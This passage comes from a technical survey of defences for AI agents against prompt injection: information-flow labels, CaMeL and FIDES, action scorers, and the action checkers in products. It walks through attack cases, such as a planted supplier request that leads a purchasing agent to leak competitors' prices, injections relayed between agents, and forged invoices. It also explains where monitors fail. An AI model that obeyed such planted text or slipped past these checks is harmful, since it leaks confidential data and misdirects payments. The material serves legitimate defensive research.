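Administrators know which information the company needs to protect and who should receive it. But they usually write rules before they know what employees will ask for, so the rules tend to be broad. An administrator might forbid an agent from sending any outside messages after it opens a contract, and learn only later that buyers send out contract end dates every week. Employees blocked by such a rule will ask for exceptions. SEAgent lets a user permanently allow a pattern that it has flagged, and the exception then overrides the original rule.

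Ji and colleagues would prefer developers or service providers to classify tools, because developers know what their tools do, including which ones can send data out. However, a developer who sells the same agent to many companies doesn't know which suppliers compete or which contract terms are secret. Sequeira and colleagues add that hand-written policies are hard to scale because each agent needs its own.

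Even a small decision about how to classify a source can create a weakness. Both of SEAgent's false positives occurred after an agent consulted Wikipedia, which Ji and colleagues had classified as unverified. They suggest that a real deployment could avoid these false positives by classifying Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would also remove a protection against instructions planted there.

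A model can write a policy from the user's request, as Progent does, or translate a company's existing rules into a formal language. This takes much less work than writing every rule by hand. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a model may leave out a clause, add a rule that the original text doesn't support, or misstate a condition. They check that every relevant requirement has a formal rule and every formal rule has a basis in the original text. FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a logic language developed for databases, so software can also search them for contradictions before the agent starts.

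These checks can't resolve an ambiguity in the company's rules. In Dhuri's study, Codex CLI lost a third of its score because it read one line differently from three other agents. A formal version of that line would have made the agents consistent, but someone would still have had to choose the right reading.

Dividing the work is probably the most practical arrangement. Developers can describe what each tool does, administrators can set limits on confidential data, and a model can propose narrower rules for each task within those limits. A person should review any translation before the monitor uses it.

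### Should the policy change with the plan?

Palumbo and colleagues require operators to finalize the policy before the agent starts, so text that the agent reads later can't change the rules, and an auditor can know them in advance. However, FORGE can't adapt its policy to a task that nobody foresaw.

Xiang and colleagues argue that the policy often has to change when the plan does. In their debugging example from the first section, a fixed policy would either stop the repair or have to be broad enough to cover every possible fault. Existing tests tend to miss this problem, because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require a new plan or a change of policy.

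An attacker can supply the reason for changing the plan or policy. The purchasing agent could report that it needs the contract archive to complete a supplier's compatibility check, and a model that had also read the quote might agree. Xiang and colleagues recommend having a separate component approve these changes. If a model makes this decision, it should see only a short, structured description of the proposed change, without the text that prompted it. This makes it harder for an attacker to give the model instructions, but the proposed change could still look relevant to the task, as with Chrome's gating function.

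A fixed plan doesn't solve the problem either, because untrusted text can still change the details of a step. Ji and colleagues showed this with CaMeL, a system that plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone. In their test, a homeowner asked an agent to give a relative access to the house, using an ID in a message. An attacker had added text to the message, and the agent gave the attacker access instead, even though it followed its original plan exactly.

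Whether a rule should change depends on what it protects. A rule about which log files a coding agent may read mostly serves the current task, so the operator can let it change after a check. A rule against giving one supplier's prices to another protects the company whatever the task, so nothing the agent reads should be able to relax it. With that rule fixed, the purchasing agent could gain access to the archive partway through its work and still be unable to send the prices to the supplier's portal, as long as the monitor could tell that the page it was about to submit came from the contracts.

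## Tracking where data came from and who may receive it

Information-flow control lets a monitor detect that a page came from the contracts. Every piece of data carries a label, and anything the agent makes from that data gets a label based on its sources. Before each tool call, the monitor compares the labels with the policy. Computer scientists developed the method for ordinary programs in the 1970s.

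### Labels and joins

A label has two parts. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

Derived data takes the join of its sources' labels, so it inherits all their restrictions. It is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only readers allowed to see every source may receive it.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen may read a contract, while Ben, Chen and Dana may read a price list. An agent combines the two in a summary, whose permitted readers are

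{Ana, Ben, Chen} ∩ {Ben, Chen, Dana} = {Ben, Chen}.

If the agent tries to send the summary to a supplier, the monitor blocks it because the supplier isn't on the list of permitted recipients. It would also block sending the summary to Ana, even if the text contained nothing from the price list, because the label depends on the inputs used to produce the summary.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) assumes, as FORGE does, that everything in a model's input may have influenced its output, so the output's label is the join of all the input labels.

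### The check before a tool call

The symbol ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than". Trusted ⊑ untrusted, and a list of readers ⊑ any shorter list it contains.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a tool call has a label ℓ, which comes from the context in which the model decided to make the call. Each argument has its own label ℓᵢ. The policy sets a bound π_f for the call and a bound πᵢ for each argument, and the call passes if

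ℓ ⊑ π_f, and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i.

The paper uses this check to express two rules. The trusted-action rule allows a call only if the model decided on it in a trusted context. It also requires any argument that needs protection, such as a payment's recipient, to be trusted. The permitted-flow rule lets a call send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

An action that changes something, such as deleting a file, must satisfy the trusted-action rule. A tool that sends data out needs to satisfy only one of the two rules. If the model decided to send a message in a trusted context, no outsider's text prompted it, so the monitor allows the message, even to someone new, on the assumption that the user wanted it sent. If an outsider's text may have prompted the message, it can go only to people who may already read the contents, so the outsider might cause a pointless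 message but not a leak.

In the purchasing example, the company could label each contract as readable by its buyers and by the supplier that signed it. The hijacked agent writes a page using an untrusted quote and contracts with several suppliers. The page is therefore untrusted and only the buyers may read it, so submitting it breaks both rules.

Labels also handle a case that the history rule in the previous section got wrong. If the employee asks the agent to tell a supplier when its current contract ends, and the agent opens only that contract, the message can go out because the supplier is a permitted reader.

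If an action has to pass only one of the two rules, mistakes can get through. Costa and colleagues note that models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted, for instance by misreading what the user wants. A planner that attached the wrong contract in a trusted context would pass the trusted-action rule. Requiring actions to pass both rules would stop this, but the employee could then never use the agent to share a document with a new reader.

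### Label creep

An ordinary agent keeps everything it has read in one input, so its context can only become more restricted as it works, a problem known as label creep. Once it has read an email from outside, every later decision counts as untrusted. If the purchasing agent has read all three suppliers' confidential quotes, its message about the end date inherits the quotes' restrictions, and the monitor blocks it.

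When Costa and colleagues added labels and policy checks to an ordinary GPT-4o agent, the share of tasks it completed in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

One remedy is to label the model's output more precisely. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds the earlier messages that influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from those alone, so that it inherits fewer restrictions.

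### Separating the planner from the text

A more thorough remedy is to stop untrusted text from reaching the planner. In 2023, Willison proposed a design for this called the Dual LLM, or dual-model, pattern. One model plans and calls tools. Ordinary software stores untrusted text in variables and gives the planner only the variable names. A second, quarantined model processes the text but has no tools.

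Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails, to go to a colleague on Slack:

1. The planner calls the mail tool. The software stores the emails in a variable and returns its name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable. The software stores the summary in a second variable and labels it untrusted.
3. The planner calls the Slack tool with the colleague's name and the name of the second variable. The software inserts the summary just before the message goes out.

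An instruction hidden in one of the emails could corrupt the summary. But the planner hasn't read the instruction, so the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient remain trusted. A policy can require both to be trusted while accepting an untrusted message body.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, both from 2025, combine this design with labels. They differ most in whether the plan may depend on what the agent retrieves.

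CaMeL's planner writes the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python, using only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions. An interpreter then runs the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). At each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call.

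The planner writes code to handle results it never receives, so it must be given their format in advance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add format descriptions to their test tools before CaMeL could work reasonably well.

Retrieved data can affect a CaMeL plan only through branches the planner has already written. For example, a program might ask the supplier about faster delivery if the quoted date is after June. The quote can determine which branch runs, but it can't add a step for collecting old contracts. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this influence branch steering and don't count it as a breach of the guarantee.

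FIDES plans one step at a time. It hides data in a variable only if the data would make the context more restricted, so the planner might see the date of an email but not its body. If the planner needs the body, it can inspect the variable. The text then enters the planner's context, which becomes untrusted, and the monitor blocks any later action that requires a trusted context.

FIDES also lets the planner limit what it sees by asking the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list. The label records which kind of answer it is. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The quarantined model answers yes, and the planner sees only that word. The quarantined model then puts the meeting details in a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer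 from an untrusted source because one bit of information is too little to contain an instruction.

CaMeL's stricter approach lets software examine a complete plan before any of it runs. CaMeLoT converts the plan's program into a model of its possible paths and checks that model against rules about the order of steps. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, an agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after the security team has approved it. If a plan breaks the rule, the planner receives the path that broke it and can revise the program. The conversion simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

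### Results and costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack. 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with its checks. AgentDojo had recorded three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues rejected them after reviewing the recorded successes by hand. Across the agents they tested, the rejected cases included actions the monitor had blocked, actions the policy allowed, and attacks that changed only the text of an answer.

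FIDES needed policy checks in addition to hiding text. With the checks switched off, 21 injections succeeded, because the planner could still inspect an untrusted variable and then act on it.

The checks were expensive in completed tasks, even when nobody was attacking:

| Agent (GPT-4o, no attack) | Office suite | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
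| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered much of the performance lost to label creep, except in the travel tasks. Many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks, so the ordinary agent lost no performance there. GPT-4o also often handled variables badly. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

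*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* reports that systems like CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. The table shows that this is a drop in percentage points. Weighted by the number of tasks in each workplace, completion falls from about 82% for the unprotected agent to about 52% for FIDES.

The gap is smaller with newer models. With GPT-5, FIDES completed 57.1% of tasks without human approval, while an ordinary agent completed 72.3% when a person approved everything it asked to do. Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies, reached 72.7% without approval. By the paper's rough estimates for GPT-4o, FIDES's extra steps made it cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much per task as an ordinary agent with labels, depending on the workplace.

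CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Later tests suggest a larger drop in performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, in which one agent delegates to four others. CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

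They also adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents. CaMeL reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, so for that model this test shows CaMeL's downside but no benefit.

### What the designs guarantee

CaMeL guarantees that an agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined by trusted information, and that every call satisfies the policy. Both guarantees are necessary. An injection can still change the details of a fixed plan, as in the house-access test in the previous section, and only the policy can catch that change.

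FIDES guarantees that every tool call satisfies the policy. Where the policy requires permitted flow, FIDES also ensures explicit secrecy. This means that if the same sequence of tool calls runs on two copies of a company's data that differ only in their secret parts, an outsider must observe the same thing in both cases. An agent therefore can't copy a secret price into a form or send a summary that contains it.

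Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from which calls the agent makes. If the agent contacts a new supplier only when the current price is above $500, the contact reveals something about the price. Timing and the size of network messages can also leak information. Costa and colleagues accept these gaps because closing them would stop the agent from taking almost any visible action after reading a secret.

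The guarantees hold under these assumptions:

- The user's request, the planning model, and the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy. A malicious plugin is outside the guarantee.
- The labels are correct when data enters the system, and the policies express what the organisation needs.
- The monitor checks every path by which data can leave. FIDES by default treats the agent's final answer as harmless, so a leak like EchoLeak's, through content that loads automatically from an answer, would require a check on answers too.
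- Labels survive when data passes from one agent to another.

The last assumption fails if each agent runs its own copy of CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked three such agents to send a coworker a summary of the applicants on Slack. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the planted text as data. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to the coworker.

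Their fix separates instructions from data in messages between agents and uses software to keep all tool results out of the instructions. With this change, no attack in their version of AgentDojo succeeded.

### When a label is wrong

AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added them, marking a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore matched the attacks exactly. The zero result shows that enforcement works, but not that a company, which doesn't know in advance where an attacker will write, could label its own data correctly.

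Suppose the company made the mistake described earlier for SEAgent and treated the suppliers' quotes as trusted because they are in its own folder. The planner could then read the third quote without making its context untrusted. If it accepted the compatibility check, the trusted-action rule would let it submit the competitors' prices. The contracts would still have the correct lists of readers, but these wouldn't prevent the submission, because satisfying either rule is enough to send data out. For highly confidential material, a company has good reason to require both.

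Lists of readers can be wrong too. FIDES treated an email's sender and recipients as its readers, although somebody may have forwarded it to others. The monitor blocks legitimate messages if a list is too short and permits leaks if it is too long. A system could also relabel a document as trusted once an injection detector finds no injection in it, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the detector.

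In a less obvious case, the user in a banking task asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts, which had a trusted label, but not the descriptions, which were stored in variables. It classified one large payment as suspicious and changed the password, and AgentDojo counted the task as a success. At a real bank, anyone who can send the user money can choose the amount, and so can influence what the agent does, even though a number can't carry an instruction.

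### When the next step depends on an email

Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls would solve it for all possible data, such as completing today's items on a to-do list. They classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data-dependent, including over 40% of those in banking and Slack. Xiang and colleagues counted only six tasks as needing a new plan or policy, probably because a planner can prepare for many data-dependent tasks by writing branches in advance.

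Branches don't help when a file could contain any instruction. In several banking tasks, the agent must read a file and do what it says. The planner in FIDES has to inspect the file, which makes its own context untrusted, so the monitor blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues regard these failures as intended, although they leave the user's bill unpaid.

Xiang and colleagues describe the same problem with a CaMeL policy that allows a payment only if the recipient comes from the user. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill sent from a certain email address, and the account details are in the invoice, the policy blocks a legitimate payment. A policy loose enough to allow that payment would also let a forged invoice redirect the money.

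Letting the quarantined model choose from a fixed list of actions makes more tasks possible, but whoever wrote the email can influence its choice. If the list includes forwarding the email, a sender might be able to trigger that. The list is safe only if the user would accept any sender triggering any action on it.

### False information that redirects nothing

The payment policy that blocks the legitimate bill can also let a fraudulent amount through. In another example from Xiang and colleagues, a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers, and the agent looks up the price online. Planted text on a web page gives too high a price. The policy allows the payment because the recipient is trusted, since the user named Joe, and the amount has no integrity requirement.

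An attack may succeed without changing any tool call. Costa and colleagues note that an email could lead the quarantined model to write an empty summary, which the agent would send as planned. In the purchasing example, the third quote could claim a certification that the scanners don't have. The agent would compare the three quotes and recommend the wrong supplier, even though the labels were correct and no rule was broken.

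A stricter policy could require the text of a message to be trusted as well as its recipient, but the agent could then never send anyone a summary of outside email. Since an answer carries a label, an interface could instead warn the employee that the recommendation depends on untrusted sources. But a comparison of suppliers' quotes always depends on such sources, so the employee would see the warning every time and would still have to check the certification.

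### Use in products by late 2026

Developers can now build agents that enforce these labels. In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026), Microsoft announced that it had added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. FIDES automatically passes labels through tool calls and applies the policies before a sensitive tool runs. Microsoft's documentation calls the feature experimental and lists confidentiality labels for public data, private data and user identity. A plain "private" label doesn't distinguish the supplier that signed a contract from its competitors. Another Microsoft article, *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, mentions labels that list who has read access, which would make that distinction.

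GitHub enforces integrity levels in its agentic workflows, which run agents on code repositories. According to GitHub, a gateway assigns a level to each issue, comment or proposed change, based on its author's relationship to the project and whether the content has become part of the main code. The gateway removes anything below the chosen minimum before the model receives it, and logs what it removed. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes this filtering as a layer on top of a general system for tracking both integrity and secrecy.

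This setting controls what the agent may read, which is simpler than tracking data through everything the agent writes. It could have protected an agent like Cline's, but that agent's job was to sort reports from the public, so filtering out strangers' reports would have left much of the work undone.

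## Scoring a planned action: what the score estimates

A rule can let the purchasing agent write to suppliers, but nobody can list in advance every message that belongs to the employee's task. An action score is a second model's estimate, made before the action runs, of whether the action belongs to that task.

### Four quantities called risk

People often call this estimate a risk score, but the name can refer to any of four quantities. They give different answers for two of the purchasing agent's actions:

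| Question | Collecting the contracts | Uploading a summary of them |
|---|---|---|
| Does the action serve the user's task? | Partly, since current terms help a buyer judge a quote | Apparently, since it completes a step in the third quote |
| Did the user authorise it? | Doubtful, since the employee asked only for a comparison of quotes | No |
| How likely is it to do harm? | Unlikely on its own | Very likely, since the page lists competitors' prices |
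| How bad would the harm be, and could anyone undo it? | Minor, and the company can end the session | Serious and permanent, since the supplier now knows the prices |

A scorer that estimates only harm would let the agent collect the contracts, while one that strictly checks authorisation would stop it. The upload is the most damaging action in the task, but it could score well for serving the task, and averaging the four answers into one number would let that score offset the missing authorisation. An authorised action can also be dangerous. If the employee tells the agent to cancel a contract, cancelling the wrong one would be expensive.

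Authorisation is hard to estimate because requests leave much unsaid. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) cites a test of PAuth, which derives permissions from the user's task. PAuth could authorise 71 of 100 tasks as originally worded without asking the user anything, and all 100 after someone made the wording more specific.

Some scorers instead estimate whether outside text influenced an action. Influence doesn't show that an action is unauthorised, because some outside text should influence the agent, as when a supplier's quote shapes its question about delivery. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested one such scorer, AgentWatcher, which flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised calls but also 4 of 24 authorised ones. In a separate experiment with 200 inputs, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 16% to 0% but also reduced task completion from 60% to 28%.

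An action's severity depends on its target. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) compares deleting a temporary file with deleting a configuration file, the same operation with very different results. Fokou's system backs up whatever a destructive action would change and can restore it later. This makes a mistaken deletion less serious, but it can't reverse a leak.

### From a score to a decision

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action runs, and c the cost of blocking a harmless one. Allowing the action has an expected cost of pL. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)c. Blocking is therefore cheaper when pL > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

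p > c / (c + L).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If L is 1,000 times c, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the company should allow the action only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the action is harmless.

Severity and reversibility affect L. If the company can restore a deleted file, L might be only twice c, which raises the threshold to about 33%. Task fit and authorisation are evidence about p, because an action that nobody asked for is more likely to be harmful. Task fit also affects c, because blocking a step that the task needs disrupts the task more than blocking an optional one.

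The formula works only if p is calibrated. For example, about one in 1,000 of the actions that a scorer gives a probability of 0.001 should be harmful. If the scorer is uncalibrated, a score of 0.001 might correspond to a true probability of 0.02, and the company would allow actions that it should block.

Several companies now sell decision models, which return a probability for each question instead of a written answer. The makers claim these probabilities are well calibrated, but *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) points out that training a model for calibration doesn't guarantee calibration on new kinds of data. The paper reports tests on six datasets and recommends validating a model on each task before relying on its scores.

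*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) measured the average gap between models' confidence in their decisions and their accuracy. For decisions inside agent loops, the gap ranged from 2.6% to 26.6%. A Gemma model was overconfident, with an average confidence of 98% and an accuracy of 79%. Kev-9B was underconfident, with an average confidence of 47% and an accuracy of 62%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found similar problems in models that screen text for harmful content, with an average gap of 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 25.8% for a version of Granite Guardian.

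Even the smallest of these gaps is 26 times the 0.1% threshold. The gaps are averages, so a model could still be accurate for very low probabilities. But to show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of low-scoring actions are harmful, a company would have to check about 3,000 of them and find no harmful ones.

A company can also use the scores only to rank actions, and choose a cut-off by testing the scorer on labelled examples from its own agent. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* uses a statistical method of this kind to certify cut-offs that keep errors within a chosen limit. The certificate would become unreliable if the agent started doing a different kind of work.

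### One call, a sequence or a whole plan

A scorer that judges one call at a time would probably pass the search of the contract archive. It could catch the upload if it received the full text of the form and recognised the competitors' prices. If it received only the tool's name and the supplier's address, the upload would look the same as a question about delivery.

A model that scores a sequence can take into account that the agent read a quote, opened four contracts and then wrote to the supplier that had sent the quote. Scoring each step separately would miss this connection. Of the three approaches, scoring a sequence is best suited to detecting leaks made up of ordinary steps, provided that the record includes what the agent read and what it is about to send.

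A sequence scorer may allow the steps that prepare a leak. *AID-Guard* (2026) tests a related check that tracks a run and compares its calls with an approved list. The check rejected 30 of 36 dangerous calls from a DeepSeek model and 11 of 17 from a Qwen model. The six calls it allowed from each model only read data, but they were the opening steps of an attacker's task. The approved list came from the benchmark's correct solutions, which a company wouldn't have.

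The score also depends on the length of the record. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives up to 20 earlier steps. If the purchasing agent opened the contracts 30 steps before the upload, a guard with this limit would not receive that step.

A whole-plan score has the advantage of being computed before any contract enters the model's input. But the purchasing agent's original plan was harmless and deserves a good score. Once the agent added the compatibility check, that score no longer described what the agent was going to do.

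The company could score the plan again after every change. This might catch the leak before the agent searched the archive, earlier than a check on the upload could. However, an agent doesn't always write its changes down, and a step such as "complete the supplier's compatibility check" doesn't specify which data will leave the company. The form's contents don't exist until the agent writes them, so the upload would still need its own check.

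### Task Shield and AlignmentCheck

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, proposed that a scorer should ask whether an action serves the user's task instead of whether it is harmful. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the instructions from each message. Those from the user become the list of tasks.
2. For every other instruction or tool call, the model gives a score from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to each of the user's tasks.
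3. Task Shield adds up these scores. If the total is zero, it blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's tasks, so that the agent can try something else.

With GPT-4o as both agent and scorer, Task Shield reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 47.7% to 2.1%. Task completion under attack rose from 50.1% to 69.8%, because the agent spent less effort on the attacker's task. Jia and colleagues ran each task only once and acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the scorer might do better.

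The contribution score isn't a probability of harm, so the threshold formula doesn't apply to it. Blocking only actions that score zero also gives the agent a lot of freedom. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to share a project budget, and searching recent files for the budget gets a medium score as a reasonable attempt. The supplier's compatibility check could easily score as high. The attacker tasks in AgentDojo are mostly unrelated to the user's task, which makes them the easiest kind for this rule to catch.

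AlignmentCheck is an experimental scorer in LlamaFirewall, Meta's set of open-source security tools for agents. It gives a language model the user's goal, a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and the latest action. The model uses the record as context but judges only the latest action. Its instructions are to pass any action related to the goal, even one that doesn't directly advance the goal, and to pass the action when in doubt. These instructions are nearly the opposite of a 0.1% threshold and would favour the compatibility check.

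*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlignmentCheck detected over 83% of hijacking attempts in Meta's own tests, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. On recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models, it reduced attack success from 17.6% to 2.9% and task completion from 47.7% to 43.1%. The check used Llama 4 Maverick, a large model, for these results. Some smaller models also stopped attacks but blocked much more legitimate work. Because the AgentDojo runs were recordings, the attacker could not respond to the check.

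### Decision models as policy gates

In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested whether decision models are cheap and accurate enough to check every action of a coding agent. Beno works for Agent Approve, which is adding such a gate to its product and used the results to choose its models.

The gate gives the model a proposed tool call and a list of rules, each describing something an action might do, such as permanently deleting data or sending data to an outside host. The model returns a probability for each rule, and ordinary software then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. The shared instructions tell the model that the user's permission doesn't change what an operation is. The scores therefore estimate what a call does, and the company's policy determines whether that is acceptable.

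Beno used 2,643 synthetic tool calls from 106 scenarios, such as cleaning up a repository or messaging a colleague. GPT-6 wrote and labelled the calls, and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled them again without access to GPT-6's labels. The two models agreed on 99.9% of labels. Beno kept 1,108 calls for the final test.

The dataset includes hard negatives, which are harmless calls that resemble dangerous ones. Examples are a trial run of a deletion, a move to the trash, and a deletion command quoted in a note. Other calls don't contain enough information to be labelled harmful or harmless. A command may send code to a location called "origin" without showing whether that is the project's own repository. Beno labelled such cases "unknown" and left them out of the detection and false-positive rates, so the rates don't measure how a gate handles missing information.

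The main comparison was between rules with a one-sentence definition and the same rules with explicit boundaries, meaning examples of what counts and what doesn't. The deletion rule, for example, specified that removing a temporary folder counts and moving a file to the trash does not. These are results for six of the models, before and after Beno added the boundaries that Claude Opus 5.5 had written:

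| Model | Hazards detected | Harmless actions interrupted | Hazardous actions missed entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 89.3% → 98.6% | 11.5% → 6.3% | 4.3% → 0.8% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 87.0% → 98.5% | 21.8% → 11.5% | 6.6% → 1.2% |
| Jev 1.14 | 89.3% → 98.2% | 30.6% → 4.8% | 3.1% → 1.3% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 77.0% → 97.5% | 24.2% → 15.5% | 8.6% → 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69.5% → 92.5% | 11.9% → 16.3% | 10.0% → 1.3% |
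| Clef Flash | 54.0% → 80.1% | 12.3% → 11.1% | 23.8% → 6.4% |

Detection improved by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points for all 23 models in this comparison, and the false-positive rate fell for 21. On 16 new scenarios, the boundaries improved detection for 22 models and reduced interruptions for 21.

The interruption rates are much higher than the error rates for single rules because the gate applied 23 rules to every action, and one false match was enough to interrupt it. With short definitions, Jev 1.14 wrongly matched a rule 2.5% of the time. If these errors were independent, about 44% of harmless actions would trigger at least one false match. The gate actually interrupted 30.6% of them (77 of 252).

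When Beno replaced specific names with general descriptions, detection by the ten strongest models tested changed by at most half a point, so stronger models weren't simply matching commands from the examples. Three strong models also did about as well when the boundaries were in ordinary paragraphs.

Part of the improvement may come from how Beno made the labels. The models that wrote the boundaries had the rulebook that guided the labelling, and Beno acknowledges that a "miss" under a short definition may be a reasonable narrower reading of the rule. The study is therefore better evidence that models can apply a written boundary than that they can find the right one themselves. This is still useful to a company, which has to set its own boundaries anyway.

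Jev 1.14 typically took 120 milliseconds to respond and cost $0.46 per thousand requests, so it is fast and cheap enough to check every call. But Beno used a cut-off of 0.5 throughout, which is justified under the threshold formula only if a missed hazard is no worse than a false alarm. The study doesn't establish that the scores are calibrated or that the models can withstand an attacker.

In the purchasing example, a rule about sending data to an outside host would match the upload, but it would also match a question about delivery. To distinguish them, the gate would need to know what the employee asked for. Beno leaves open how much the user's request would help.

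### What a scorer should receive

In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the user's request. They recorded 100 runs by agents that test computer systems for security weaknesses. The tasks tempted the agents to go beyond what the client had allowed, for example by accessing a forbidden machine. Five professional testers labelled all 4,897 tool calls, of which 7.7% were out of scope.

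Caldwell and colleagues then gave eight models different amounts of information about each call. The table shows the share of out-of-scope calls that four of them caught:

| Model | General policy only | With the user's request | With the request and earlier calls | With the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 78.8% | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6% | 94.2% | 86.0% | 84.1% |
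| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 90.7% | 59.3% | 64.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 80.8% | 42.8% | 43.6% |

Without the request, the models missed almost all violations, because only the request specified which machines were off limits. Including earlier calls helped GLM-5.2 but made the three Claude models catch fewer violations. Sonnet 4.6 flagged 5.6% of calls instead of 14.7%, although a larger share of its flags were correct. A company therefore can't assume that a longer record will improve its scorer.

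The best setting also depends on how harmful a missed violation is compared with a false alarm. In 1,000 calls at this rate of violations, Opus 4.8 given only the request would miss about five fewer violations than GLM-5.2 given earlier calls, but raise about 49 more false alarms. Ignoring the price of running the models, Opus is the better choice if a missed violation is more than about nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

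Tool results and the agent's reasoning can help a scorer too, but both may contain an attacker's text, which could mislead the scorer as well as the agent. Caldwell and colleagues did not test such attacks and warn that their results may overstate how much a scorer can safely gain from more context.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that a separate model receive only the user's message and decide whether that message authorises the specific action. Planted text can't mislead this model directly, because the model never receives it. But some requests depend on other text. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list, which includes paying the electricity bill. A scorer without the list can't determine that the user wanted the payment, so Task Shield also reads tool results.

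Other designs withhold only some of the text. AlignmentCheck doesn't receive tool results directly, but it receives the agent's reasoning. That reasoning can expose a hijack, since agents sometimes write that they are following a website's instructions, but it can also repeat an attacker's false explanation. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* receives the request, earlier steps and the complete arguments of the proposed call, but not the agent's reasoning. The arguments may still include text that the agent copied from an untrusted source. The developers of Chrome's action checker and Claude Code's classifier also had to choose what text to include.

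The labels described in the previous section can give the scorer context without the untrusted text. If the company's software records that a page came from confidential contracts, the scorer can use that fact without reading the supplier's quote. Fokou's system passes such labels to its checks, which include fixed rules and a language model. It blocked 98.9% of 280 test attacks with no false positives. Fokou tested all of these parts together, so the result doesn't show how much the labels contributed.

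## Action checkers in products: design and error rates

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each sell an agent with a second model that checks proposed actions before they run. The three checkers differ in which actions they review and how much text they receive. Their measured error rates depend heavily on the test.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

The User Alignment Critic is a separate model, built with Gemini, that checks whether each action Chrome's agent proposes serves the user's goal. It runs after the planning model has chosen an action, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart. Parker says that the critic receives only metadata about the action, and that neither it nor the gating function for Agent Origin Sets receives unfiltered web content.

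When the critic vetoes an action, it returns feedback to the planning model, which can revise its plan. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner but points out that it also has a simpler job. How well it can do that job depends on what the metadata contain, which Parker doesn't specify. If the purchasing agent worked in Chrome and the metadata showed only that it wanted to submit a form to a supplier, the critic couldn't tell a leak from a question about delivery. If the metadata included the form's text, the critic might recognise the competitors' prices, but it would also receive anything the agent had copied from the supplier's quote.

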